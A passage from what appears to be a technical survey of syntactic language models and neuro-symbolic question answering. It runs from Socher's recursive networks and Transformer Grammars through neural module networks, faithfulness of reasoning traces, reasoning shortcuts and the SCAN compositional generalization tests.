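Most neural parsers produced a syntax tree as their final output. Other researchers wanted networks to use the tree to process a sentence, combining words into phrases and phrases into the full sentence in the order set by the grammar. Jordan Pollack's network had done this around 1990 with tiny artificial vocabularies, and from 2011 Richard Socher and colleagues at Stanford University did it with ordinary English.

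### A vector for every phrase

Socher's recursive neural networks start from a parse tree and a vector for each word. At each node of the tree, the network joins the vectors of the two parts end to end, multiplies them by a table of weights W and adds a constant. The function tanh then squeezes every number into the range from -1 to 1:

```
phrase = tanh(W × [left; right] + constant)
```

With invented weights, vectors of two numbers and a constant of zero, the phrase "the dog" comes out like this:

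```
the = (0.1, -0.4)      dog = (0.9, 0.3)

W  =   0.5   0    1   0
        0   0.5   0   1

first number     tanh(0.5 × 0.1    + 1 × 0.9)  =  tanh(0.95)  =  0.74
second number    tanh(0.5 × (-0.4) + 1 × 0.3)  =  tanh(0.10)  =  0.10

the dog          (0.74, 0.10)
```

The result has the same length as a word vector, as in Pollack's network, so the network can then use the same W to combine it with the vector for "chased the cat".

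This version only adds the contributions of the two parts together, so "not" has much the same effect whatever follows it. In 2013 Socher and colleagues let the parts multiply each other as well. Each number k of the phrase vector now also depends on every product of two input numbers, and each product has its own weight in a second table, V:

```
x = [left; right]
phrase_k = tanh( sum over i and j of  x_i × V_ijk × x_j   +   (W × x)_k )
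```

To train this network, they ran a parser on 11,855 sentences from film reviews and had people rate each of the 215,154 phrases in the resulting trees from very negative to very positive. The network correctly classified 85.4% of whole sentences as positive or negative, up from about 80% for earlier systems. It also handled negation better.

The tree may not account for much of this accuracy, since ratings of phrases give any network far more to learn from than ratings of whole sentences. In 2014 Yoon Kim reached 88.1% on the same task with a network that does not use the trees and works on short runs of neighbouring words.

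### Writing the sentence and the tree together

Socher's networks could judge a sentence but not write one. Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, described a model that generates the words and the tree together. At each step it opens a phrase, writes a word or closes the phrase it opened most recently. It keeps unfinished material on a stack, a list in which items go on and come off at the same end. "The dog chased the cat" takes thirteen steps:

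```
     action         stack afterwards
 1   open S         (S
 2   open NP        (S  (NP
 3   write the      (S  (NP  the
 4   write dog      (S  (NP  the  dog
 5   close          (S  [the dog]
 6   open VP        (S  [the dog]  (VP
 7   write chased   (S  [the dog]  (VP  chased
 8   open NP        (S  [the dog]  (VP  chased  (NP
 9   write the      (S  [the dog]  (VP  chased  (NP  the
10   write cat      (S  [the dog]  (VP  chased  (NP  the  cat
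11   close          (S  [the dog]  (VP  chased  [the cat]
12   close          (S  [the dog]  [chased the cat]
13   close          [the dog chased the cat]
```

Square brackets mark a finished phrase, which takes up one place on the stack and has one vector. At step 5 the model takes "the" and "dog" off the stack. One LSTM reads the label NP and then the two words from left to right, another reads the label and then the words from right to left, and the model combines their final states into the vector for "the dog".

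The model computes the probability of each action from vectors that summarize the stack and all the words and actions so far. In the probabilistic grammar for the telescope sentence, by contrast, the rule VP → V NP always had a probability of 0.7. Like Kitaev and Klein's later parser, the model has no rules about what a phrase can contain, so people can read the tree it built for a sentence but can't look up a rule that explains it.

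Researchers usually score language models by their perplexity, which is e raised to the average error per word, so lower is better. An average error of 2.30 gives a perplexity of about 10, as if the model were choosing between ten equally likely words each time. For a model that builds trees, the probability of a sentence is the sum of its probabilities with each possible tree. There are too many trees to add up, so Dyer and colleagues estimated the sum from trees that a companion parser produced.

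The model's perplexity on the English treebank test was 105.2, compared with 113.4 for an LSTM that generated only words. The gap was wider in Chinese, 148.5 against 207.3. As a parser, the model reached an F1 of 93.3 in English and 86.9 in Chinese, both records at the time.

These are corrected figures. The first version of the program had a bug that replaced the last part of every phrase with a second copy of the phrase's label, so "the hungry cat" became "NP the hungry NP". With the bug, F1 was lower, at 92.4 in English and 82.7 in Chinese, so composing phrases properly helped with parsing. But English perplexity was slightly better with the bug, at 102.4, so a model can apparently predict words well even when its phrase vectors leave out the most important word.

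Subject-verb agreement, which Elman had used to test his networks, tests the phrases more directly. Earlier work had suggested that LSTMs fail at it when several other nouns stand between the subject and the verb. In 2018 Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues found that a large enough LSTM does well, but that a recurrent neural network grammar makes fewer mistakes, especially in the hard cases. They also trained an LSTM to generate the brackets of the tree along with the words, without composing phrases. It did no better at agreement than an LSTM trained only on the words, so the grammar's advantage seemed to come from composing phrases.

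### Transformer Grammars

Recurrent neural network grammars were slow to train because every sentence needed its own sequence of compositions. *Transformer Grammars* (Sartran, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) achieved an effect similar to composition in a transformer by restricting which earlier tokens each token can attend to. These restrictions can be computed from the trees before training starts, so the transformer can still process many positions at once.

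The model writes the tree as part of the text, with a label on every bracket and two copies of each closing bracket:

```
(S (NP the dog NP) NP) (VP chased (NP the cat NP) NP) VP) VP) S) S)
```

The first copy composes the phrase and the second predicts what comes next. For the beginning of the sentence, the restrictions are:

```
token           earlier tokens it can use    what it is for
the             (S  (NP                      predicting the next token
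dog             (S  (NP  the                 predicting the next token
NP), copy 1     (NP  the  dog                computing a vector for the phrase
NP), copy 2     (S  NP)                      predicting the next token
(VP             (S  NP)                      predicting the next token
chased          (S  NP)  (VP                 predicting the next token
```

In the last three rows, NP) is the first copy, which now stands for the whole phrase. No later token can attend to "the" or "dog" again. If the subject is "the dogs near the cat", the model must predict "chase" or "chases" from the phrase's single vector, so training pushes the model to encode in it that the phrase is plural. Each level of nesting also requires a layer, because the vector for a sentence is computed from phrase vectors in the layer below. A word nested five phrases deep can therefore affect the sentence's vector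 only if the model has at least five layers, and these models had sixteen.

Sartran and colleagues compared three kinds of model, each with 252 million weights, on about 40 million words of news. They trained 100 models of each kind from different random starting points. They measured perplexity and also used a syntax test by Jennifer Hu and colleagues, which checks whether a model assigns lower probability to a continuation where the syntax makes it less likely. For instance, a model should give a full stop a lower probability after "As the dog slept" than after "The dog slept".

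| Model | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, whole documents | Syntax test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 31.2 | 23.1 | 69.5 |
| Words and brackets, ordinary attention | 29.8 | 22.1 | 80.2 |
| Transformer Grammar | 30.3 | 26.3 | 82.5 |

The brackets alone raised the score on the syntax test by 10.7 points, and composing phrases and hiding their words added another 2.3. By contrast, Kuncoro found that brackets without composition did not help an LSTM.

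The trees also had to be correct. When Sartran and colleagues replaced them with trees built mechanically, for example by grouping the first two words and then adding one word at a time, the Transformer Grammar's score on the syntax test fell to between 52 and 57.

The Transformer Grammar even beat Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that scored 79.7. The comparison is uneven, though, because Chinchilla had only the words of each test sentence, while the Transformer Grammar also used parse trees. It calculated a sentence's probability by adding up the probabilities it gave to 300 candidate trees from a separate parser, which had learned from trees that linguists had checked. Sartran and colleagues acknowledge that giving weight to good parses makes the test easier.

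Hiding the words hurt predictions most on whole documents. News articles repeat names, and an ordinary transformer can attend to an earlier name and copy it, while a Transformer Grammar has only the vector of the phrase or sentence that contained the name. The Transformer Grammar fell furthest behind the model with brackets and ordinary attention on rare words. The gap was also larger for words that had appeared in earlier sentences than for words new to the document.

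Human readers may rely on both kinds of memory. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, measured how widely a Transformer Grammar and an ordinary transformer spread their attention at every word of ten stories. One theory of reading predicts that people slow down when several earlier items compete to be remembered. The Transformer Grammar's measure predicted the reading times of 180 people better than the ordinary transformer's, and each explained some variation that the other did not. The effects were small, with an increase of one standard deviation in the Transformer Grammar's measure adding 2.9 milliseconds to the predicted reading time, when the average was 335. The Transformer Grammar was also given the correct tree for every sentence, which readers have to work out for themselves.

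### Sixteen designs

A Transformer Grammar combines several design choices that can be made separately. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve and colleagues, 2025) varied four of them: whether every phrase has exactly two parts, whether the model marks a phrase before or after generating its contents, whether the transformer or a small extra network combines the phrase's parts into one representation, and whether the phrase's words are hidden afterwards. The study trained models with all sixteen combinations, each about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and compared them with a model that generated only words and one that generated words and brackets with ordinary attention.

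The plain model scored 64.1 on the syntax test, and the model with brackets scored 73.1. The best of the sixteen designs, which hides words, scored 82.4. Four designs scored between 41 and 52, worse than using no trees. Only these four used the small extra network on phrases with any number of parts, which was probably too hard for it.

The ranking was quite different for summaries of BBC articles. Zhao and colleagues scored these by how many words and word sequences they share with a summary written by a person. The plain model got 18.8, and the model with brackets and ordinary attention got the best score, 20.9. They tested eight of the sixteen designs on this task. The four that hide words all scored below the plain model, and the other four scored between 20.3 and 20.8. The models with trees may have had an advantage here, because they also received a parser's trees for the article.

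In *Does Traversal Order Matter?*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict between grammar and summaries. Hiding words generally raised BLiMP scores a little but always made summaries clearly worse, whatever order the models wrote the tree in. One new order, in which the model lists all the parts of a phrase before filling in any of them, improved the summaries, but the usual order remained better for BLiMP. For "The dog chased the cat", a model using the new order lists a noun phrase and a verb phrase before it writes "the dog".

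The effect of brackets on perplexity is less clear. Sartran and colleagues found that brackets improved it on whole documents, but Zhao and colleagues found that they made it worse, at 20.0 compared with 17.3 for the plain model. The figures for models with trees are upper limits on the true perplexity, because the calculation includes only some of the possible trees.

### Trees against meaningless pauses

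All of these experiments used small models and little text. In October 2026, Wang, Tu and colleagues reported much larger experiments in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*. They started with twelve configurations of about 100 million weights, one a plain model and the other eleven varying how the tree was written and what each token could attend to. They tested eight of the twelve again at 500 million weights. At one billion weights they trained only a plain model, two models with brackets and ordinary attention, and two controls, on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages.

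The controls address a problem that affects this whole line of research. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for every token. Brackets make the text longer, so a model that writes them does more calculation per word, whatever the brackets mean. If it does better, the reason could be the grammar or just the extra calculation. Wang and colleagues therefore trained models on text with one or two pause tokens after every ordinary token. A pause token has a vector that the model learns but carries no information about the sentence. Two pauses per token make the text three times as long, while brackets make it about 2.4 times as long, or 3.2 times if each closing bracket appears twice.

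| Model | BLiMP, 100 million weights | BLiMP, 500 million | BLiMP, 1 billion | Average on 11 tasks, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 70.77 | 72.31 | 79.65 | 53.20 |
| One pause | 70.85 | 70.85 | 80.83 | 55.17 |
| Two pauses | 72.59 | 72.69 | 80.36 | 55.80 |
| Brackets | 80.95 | 82.76 | 81.79 | 53.56 |
| Brackets, closing ones doubled | 81.46 | 83.72 | 80.98 | 55.88 |
| Transformer Grammar | 83.28 | 83.32 | not trained | not trained |

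In the two smaller model sizes, adding brackets raised BLiMP scores by more than ten points, while adding pauses raised them by less than two, so the gain came from the grammar. The models with brackets also wrote better summaries than those with pauses.

At one billion weights, the gain on BLiMP was only about two points over the plain model and about one point over the better of the two pause models. The scores with brackets were almost the same as at 500 million weights, but the plain model's score was more than seven points higher. The plain model had probably learned from the additional text much of what the trees had provided. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the models with 500 million weights had learned from only 0.8 billion tokens of BBC news, and Wang and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't isolate its effect. Each BLiMP score also comes from a single trained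 model.

The eleven tasks are multiple-choice or yes/no tests of common sense, school science and general knowledge. The better of the two tree models scored 2.68 points more than the plain model, but the model with two pauses did almost exactly as well as the tree model. Without that comparison, the gain would have looked like a success for grammar. The tree model was clearly better on one task, yes/no questions about a passage, and the pause model on another, choosing a plausible continuation of a text. On the other nine, the differences could easily be due to chance. Without the yes/no questions, the pause model would lead by 55.04 to 54.71. The tree model also had a parser analyse every question and answer for it, which the pause model did not.

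At this size, there was no sign that correct trees helped general understanding more than extra calculation did. They did keep a small advantage on grammar. On the syntax test, the models with brackets scored 89.0 and 90.0, the plain model 88.0 and the models with pauses about 86.5. One billion weights is small compared with models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 400 times as many. Trees might help a large model in some way these tests don't measure, but the trend gives little reason to expect it.

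### Adding structure at lower cost

Trees have drawbacks even where they help. All of the training text has to go through a parser first, which takes time and introduces errors, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the errors matter. Longer text means that training and using the model take more computation. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, a plain model took 5.6 milliseconds to generate a token of text, while the models with trees took between 26 and 84 milliseconds, partly because they had to keep track of alternative trees. Hiding words also rules out some of the fastest standard software for attention. Apart from the Chinese results of 2016, nearly all of this evidence is about English, which has unusually good parsers. Many languages have no large treebank to train a parser on.

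Some of these drawbacks depend on the kind of tree. A dependency tree links each word directly to the word it depends on, without grouping words into phrases. In "the dog chased the cat", for example, "dog" and "cat" both link to "chased". *Dependency Transformer Grammars* (2024) reported better perplexity and syntax test results with dependency trees than with phrase trees, though the model still adds extra tokens to the text.

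*GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the extra tokens. The model uses dependency graphs, in which a word can depend on several others. For example, a graph of "The dog tried to sleep" can link "dog" to both "tried" and "sleep". Each time the model generates a word, a small added module predicts its links to earlier words. The model then calculates three numbers for every earlier word: how many links it has, how far it is from the new word along the links, and how far it is from the root of the graph. It converts these numbers into a vector, which it adds to that earlier word's attention key. The graph can therefore change how much attention an earlier word receives, but it never blocks attention to that word.

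With the best of four kinds of graph, the score on the syntax test rose from 72.1 to 79.7, while perplexity stayed almost the same (14.9 instead of 14.8). A larger plain model scored only 71.8, so the added weights don't explain the gain. The BLiMP score rose by just 0.6 points. Generating text was about 18% slower with a single candidate graph than with a plain model, and 54% slower with a Dependency Transformer Grammar.

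Because the text doesn't change, Huang and colleagues could also add their module to GPT-2 after its original training. The resulting model beat an ordinary GPT-2 with the same additional training by 0.3 to 1.2 points on all four language-understanding tasks, and gained 0.1 on BLiMP. These are small gains for an old model, and the method still requires parsing the training text into graphs.

Training a model on a formal language before English requires no parser. In 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues at New York University trained transformers on strings of matching brackets before showing them any English. A model with one billion weights needed about a third fewer training tokens to predict English as well as one trained only on English, and it did better on tests of grammar. Other formal languages, without nested or matching structure, helped less. This is one of the more promising results,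 since the method takes little extra computation and still produces an ordinary transformer. But the model learned from only about 1.6 billion tokens of English, and the 2026 results with trees show how much an early advantage can shrink with more text.

Zanzotto and colleagues took the opposite approach and built a whole parsing algorithm into a network. They start from the CKY table, which records the category of each run of words. With the gaps between words numbered from 0 to 5, the fact that "the dog" is an NP becomes [0][NP][2], a product of three square tables of numbers. A rule becomes a product that contains inverses, so that multiplying it by the right neighbours cancels everything except the new entry:

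```
the dog                         [0][NP][2]
chased the cat                  [2][VP][5]
S → NP VP, meeting at gap 2     [2]⁻¹[NP]⁻¹ [S] [VP]⁻¹[2]⁻¹

[0][NP][2] × [2]⁻¹[NP]⁻¹ [S] [VP]⁻¹[2]⁻¹ × [2][VP][5]  =  [0][S][5]
```

The result, [0][S][5], means that the whole string is a sentence. The network adds all the entries into one table, P, and all the rules into another, R, so the product P × R × P applies every rule everywhere at once. After each round, another step removes some of the noise that the approximate inverses leave. The starting table and the rules are both numeric, so training can adjust the rules.

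Zanzotto and colleagues tested the network on random strings from a toy grammar. With the grammar built in, it filled in the table with an F1 of 0.775. When it had to learn the rules from random starting values, F1 was only 0.290, so training did not find the grammar. On short strings, the version with the grammar built in reached 0.806, compared with 0.724 for gpt-oss-20B, a language model with about 20 billion weights that was given only a few examples. An ordinary CKY program, which the researchers used to produce the correct answers, fills in the same tables without errors.

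## Questions turned into programs, and whether the programs explain the answers, 2015 to 2026

A syntactic language model puts every sentence through the same network, but different questions call for different computations. Answering "Where is the dog?" about a picture requires finding the dog and describing its location, while "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?" requires finding the sphere, then the red cubes to its left, and then counting them. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues used the grammar of each question to assemble a network for it from small reusable networks called modules.

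### A network for each question

An ordinary parser first works out which words depend on which. Fixed rules reduce the result to a short formula, such as color(truck) for "What color is the truck?", and then turn the formula into a plan for the network. The innermost words, such as "truck", become modules that look for something in the image. Words further out become modules that shift or combine the earlier results, and the outermost word becomes a module that gives the answer.

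With the module names that later versions use, the plan for the question about cubes is:

```
count(filter[cube](filter[red](relate[left](find[sphere]))))
```

Suppose the picture contains five objects. Every module except the last gives each object a number between 0 and 1, which is high if the object belongs to the set that the module should pick out. With invented numbers:

```
                A          B          C           D              E
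                red cube   red cube   blue cube   green sphere   red cube
                on left    on left    on left     in middle      on right

find[sphere]    0.02       0.01       0.03        0.97           0.02
relate[left]    0.98       0.96       0.95        0.02           0.03
filter[red]     0.96       0.93       0.04        0.01           0.03
filter[cube]    0.95       0.90       0.04        0.00           0.03

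count           0.95 + 0.90 + 0.04 + 0.00 + 0.03  =  1.92, or about 2
```

In the original version, the numbers belonged to positions in the image instead of whole objects. In both versions, every step is arithmetic, so training can pass the error in the final answer back through all the modules. Andreas and colleagues stress that the modules' names are only labels and that each module learns its behaviour from questions and answers. The "red" module, for example, is used for every question about red things, which should push it towards detecting them.

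They tested the design on 244 yes/no questions about simple arrangements of coloured shapes. It answered 90.6% correctly, while a network without modules scored 65.3%, hardly better than always giving the more common answer (63.0%). When they left the longest questions out of training, the system still answered 89.7% of them correctly.

The modules helped much less on photographs. Alone they scored 42.7%, below the 48.8% of a network given only the question. Andreas and colleagues therefore added an LSTM that processed the whole question and could learn, for instance, that bears are usually brown. The combination scored 55.1%, one point above the best earlier system. Most questions about the photographs needed only a step or two, so there was little structure to exploit. The parser also sometimes got the structure wrong, such as when it reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a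 work day?" to be(people, likely).

### Programs that run on a list of objects

Much of the later work used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders that Justin Johnson and colleagues released in 2017. A program generated the questions from 90 templates, so each question comes with the exact steps that answer it.

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, replaced the neural modules with ordinary Python code. One part of their system uses neural networks to turn the picture into a table that lists each object's shape, colour, material, size and position. Another network, an encoder-decoder, translates the question into a program, which then runs on the table:

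```
step                    result
scene                   A, B, C, D, E
filter_shape[sphere]    D
unique                  D, as a single object
relate_left             A, B, C
filter_color[red]       A, B
filter_shape[cube]      A, B
count                   2
```

LUNAR had answered questions about moon rocks in much the same way, except that people filled in its database and wrote its translation rules. The new system got 99.8% of the CLEVR questions right, compared with 92.6% for people. It first trained on 4,000 pictures with every object labelled and 270 questions with their programs, three for each template. It then trained on the rest of the roughly 700,000 training questions with only the answers, and received a reward whenever its program produced the right answer. With one program per template instead of three, accuracy was only 74.4%. The best earlier system reached 99.1%, but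 it was trained with programs for all 700,000 questions.

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, trained a system without giving it the programs or the labels for colour and shape. The system learns a vector for each concept, such as "cube", and the closer an object's vector is to it, the higher the probability that the object is a cube. The program runs on these probabilities, as in the module example, so the system can use a wrong answer to correct its concepts. Training starts with simple questions about scenes of at most three objects and moves on to spatial relations and longer questions. With 5,000 pictures and 20 questions about each, the system reached 98.9% accuracy. Two strong neural systems reached about 99% with all 70,000 training pictures, but 54.2% and 67.3% with a tenth of them.

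These savings in data are real, but people supplied a good deal of knowledge in other forms. They wrote the list of operations, which covers every question in the test, and the code that counts and compares. Mao and colleagues also used an object detector trained on 4,000 generated pictures with a box around each object. CLEVR's world is also tiny, with three shapes, two materials and eight colours.

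The best measure of how much the artificial language helped is performance on questions that people wrote about CLEVR pictures. The system of Yi and colleagues scored about 67% on these. The pictures were of the same kind as before, so nearly all of the 33-point drop must come from the questions. On photographs, the system of Mao and colleagues did about as well as ordinary neural networks and relied on an existing parser to produce its programs. One of its best results on CLEVR was 98.8% on larger scenes with harder questions, after training on simple questions about scenes with fewer than six objects. But its question parser had already been trained on the full range of questions, so this result is weak evidence of how well the system understands more complex language.

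### Modules that do something else

A trace such as "find the sphere, look left, keep the red things, count" is legible because a reader can follow how it would lead to an answer. It is faithful only if the system actually reaches its answers that way. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and ties it to the network's intermediate values, because a network can reach the same correct answer in many ways.

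The Python program's steps from the table to the answer are faithful by construction. The instruction filter_color[red] returns exactly the objects that the table lists as red. Neural modules have no such guarantee, and for several years researchers mostly judged them by looking at a few examples.

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) systematically tested whether each module performed its intended step. In one test, the network had to judge whether sentences about pairs of photographs were true or false. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects that each module should pick out, and the researchers used F1 to compare these boxes with the modules' choices. They gave the network the correct programs, so mistakes in translating the sentences could not affect the result.

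The version with the most flexible counting module judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as the plain transformer it used to process the images and text (71.7%). But its modules mostly did not perform the operations they were named for. Their F1 was 0.11, while the highest score possible with the network's object detector was 0.89.

The counting module caused much of the problem. It had access to the image as well as to the numbers from earlier modules, so it could learn to find the right objects itself, and training did little to make "find" and "filter" perform their intended functions. A simpler counting module that used only the earlier numbers and the overlap between boxes raised F1 to 0.28.

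Another problem came from the transformer, whose vector for a word also contains information about the words around it. In a sentence about llamas eating, the module find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was searching for eating llamas. Subramanian and colleagues therefore hid the rest of the sentence from each module. They also trained "find" and "filter" beforehand on other questions, with labels for the correct objects. Together with the simpler counting module, these changes raised F1 to 0.47 but reduced accuracy to 68.7%. The improvement was uneven, with a score of 0.71 for find[dogs] but only 0.05 for safety pins.

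They also tested modules that answer questions about written passages, where many of the questions need some arithmetic. They measured faithfulness by how much probability each module gave to the right words, on a scale where lower is better. Training with extra labels, which marked the numbers and dates that some modules should find, improved this score from 11.2 to 6.5 and made the answers slightly better. In a version that learned without example programs, adding a module that could skip the program and answer straight from the text raised the F1 of the answers from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the faithfulness score from 6.9 to 9.5.

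On text, faithful modules also handled new combinations better. After training on questions about maximums and "greater than", the system scored 32.3 on questions about minimums and "less than" without the extra labels, and 78.3 with them. On photographs, however, the least faithful of the three models compared tended to generalize best.

### Whether the traces help people

Even a faithful trace is useful only if people can learn from it. Hu, Andreas and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested this for module networks, so they ran one, reported in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018). They compared their module network with MAC, a more accurate network that also works in steps but has no named modules. For both networks, people could see which words and parts of the picture received attention at each step.

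| System | How clear the steps seemed (1 to 4) | Correct guesses about success or failure | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, trained on plans from experts | 3.47 | 54.5% | 96.5% |
| Modules, no plans from experts | 3.33 | 62.5% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 98.9% |

The middle column shows how often people correctly guessed whether the system had got the question right, after seeing its steps but not its final answer. The system was right half the time, so blind guessing would score 50%. The margins of error are nearly seven points either way, so the modules that people found clearest gave them no detectable help in predicting mistakes. Hu and colleagues suspect that training on expert plans had taught the network to produce plausible plans without using them to solve the problem. When the network was trained without expert plans, people did better than chance, but the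 study was too small to show that they did better than with MAC.

Evaluations like this have not become routine. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of symbolic explanations for neural networks, recommends that researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy and include user studies or protocols for auditors when the stakes are high.

### Right answers from the wrong symbols

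Replacing the modules with exact code moves the problem to the symbols that the code receives. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses "reasoning shortcuts", in which a system answers accurately and reasons by the rules, but its symbols don't mean what people think they mean.

Learning to read handwritten digits from their sums alone, as networks can with DeepProbLog, is enough to produce one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) has an example with four digits in which a network can swap 1 and 2 and still satisfy every constraint. The following case works the same way:

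```
images    correct sum    intended reading    1 and 2 swapped

training
0, 0      0              0 + 0 = 0           0 + 0 = 0
0, 3      3              0 + 3 = 3           0 + 3 = 3
1, 2      3              1 + 2 = 3           2 + 1 = 3

new
1, 1      2              1 + 1 = 2           2 + 2 = 4
```

The swapped network makes no errors on the training sums, so further training on them would not change it. Its trace for the new question, 2 + 2 = 4, is easy to read and arithmetically correct. The swap is possible because 1 and 2 play the same role in the examples.

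Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, discuss the limits of two natural remedies, and the example helps show why they can fail. One remedy is to require that the network can redraw each image from its symbol. This would rule out a third solution, reading 1 as 0 and 2 as 3, because images of 0 and 1 would then share a symbol. It would not rule out the swap, where each digit still has its own symbol. The other remedy is to label some of the digits directly. Labeling 0 and 3 would not help here, but labeling 1 would leave only the correct reading, as would adding the sum 1 + 1 = 2. In a realistic system, with many more symbols and rules, it's much harder to know which labels or examples are missing. Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are difficult to deal with and cast doubt on how interpretable existing systems are.

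Language has the same symmetries, which is why "Utah borders Idaho" had a scrambled parse that still gave the correct formula. Yi and colleagues found a similar problem on CLEVR. In one test, all the cubes in the training pictures were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all the cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. On new pictures with the colours swapped, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, because the network that filled in the table had learned to recognise shapes partly by colour. The labels had not prevented this, because every label in the training pictures was correct whether "cube" meant a shape or a set of colours. A program that selected cubes might therefore pick out a yellow cylinder and still carry out every later step correctly.

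The case also shows a practical advantage of explicit symbols, because the researchers could trace the failure to one column of the table. When they gave the shape recogniser greyscale pictures and left the question parser and the Python code unchanged, accuracy on the new pictures rose to 98.4%. In a single large network, the fault would have been harder to find and to repair separately. But the researchers knew in advance that the colours had changed, and someone reading only the programs would have seen nothing wrong.

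### Promises and published results

Three reviews have compared the claims for neuro-symbolic language systems with what the systems achieved. In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) looked for five promised benefits: reasoning, generalization beyond the training data, interpretability, learning from little data, and transfer to new subjects. Systems with logic compiled into the network showed the most benefits. The type of network and how it represented knowledge made no clear difference. They also found that studies defined reasoning so differently that their conclusions were not always consistent, so any count of the benefits achieved is rather unreliable.

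Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic NLP*, take the opposite view. They distinguish between injective and federative systems. Injective systems, such as syntactic language models, put symbols into a network or its training data. In a federative system, such as that of Yi and colleagues, a network and a symbolic program work separately and exchange results. According to their review, federative systems consistently perform better but have received too little attention.

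The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, since one is about the number of goals met and the other is about performance. The earlier review also predates most language models that pass problems to theorem provers, an important kind of federative system. The case against injection is fairly well supported. Lappin (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI*, reports that adding parse trees to transformers usually improved accuracy by one or two points, and that such gains tend to shrink as the ordinary network gets more data. The experiments with brackets and pause tokens also support it. Lappin had less evidence for federative systems and called their advantage a conjecture. That evidence came from image classification and from optimisation puzzles, where a solver helped one language model a great deal but another did poorly even with the solver.

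The least favourable review is by Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, at the University of Bologna. They examined 172 papers from 2017 to 2024 and, for seven systems, set the published score beside that of a black-box rival:

| Task | Neuro-symbolic score | Difference from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relations between things named in a document | 77.9 | +10.8 |
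| Common sense about time, in dialogues | 71.5 | +6.5 |
| Detecting false posts from text and image | 84.4 | -3.7 |
| Writing replies in task-based dialogues | 10.6 | -9.4 |
| Common sense about time, multiple choice | 69.0 | -10.5 |
| Finding the object that a sentence describes in a 3D scene | 67.0 | -10.5 |
| Checking factual claims | 70.3 | -20.0 |

Five of the seven systems scored lower than their rivals. One of the two leads is doubtful, because the system in the second row got credit if the right answer was among its top two, while its rival, GPT-3.5, had to put it first. The table can't show how much the symbols themselves helped or hurt, because the systems and their rivals also differed in other ways. For example, the claim checker was trained on a small dataset, and the rival of the detector of false posts probably had better vision models.

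Delvecchio and colleagues left out synthetic tests and toy tasks because they found that researchers often tailored these to the strengths of their own methods. They credit CLEVR with driving progress in spatial reasoning, but think the many successors to Mao's system have reached diminishing returns. The system in the sixth row is one of those successors.

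## Tests of whether networks recombine known parts, 2018 to 2026

Unlike photographs and news articles, artificial tests like CLEVR let researchers control exactly which combinations appear in a network's training data. Since 2018, researchers have used this control to build several tests of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about. In each, the training data includes all the parts a network needs, and the test contains new arrangements of them. Researchers call success on such tests compositional generalization.

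### Jump, and jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, wrote a small grammar for SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions:

```
jump                                  JUMP
jump left                             LTURN JUMP
jump thrice                           JUMP JUMP JUMP
turn left twice                       LTURN LTURN
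jump opposite left and walk thrice    LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK
```

The study tested 180 variants of a recurrent encoder-decoder. The best variant, trained on a random 80% of the commands, got 99.8% of the rest right. Those remaining commands were not in the training data, but their longer pieces had usually appeared there many times.

In a harder test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, plus every command without "jump", such as "run twice". The networks were then tested on all the longer commands with "jump". Anyone who understands "jump", "run" and "run twice" should understand "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the test commands right. In the same test with "turn left" instead of "jump", the best network got 90.3% right. The action LTURN appears in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appears only in the answer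 to "jump".

The networks' vectors also suggest that the network had not put "jump" in the same class as the other verbs, so what it knew about "run twice" did not carry over. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, "run" scored 0.73 with "look", but "jump" scored no higher than 0.15 with any training command. Adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training set helped only gradually, although somebody who had understood the rule would hardly need one. Accuracy on the remaining commands was 38.3% with eight added and 88.4% with 32.

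Length was another obstacle. Networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions got at most 20.8% right on sequences of 24 to 48.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization, and added the reverse task of turning actions into commands. Networks that did well in one direction didn't always do well in the other. Specialized designs soon improved on the "jump" result. For example, *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) used one part of the network for the meanings of single words and another for their order. But SCAN is so small that a design that works on it may not work on English.

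### Measuring how new a combination is

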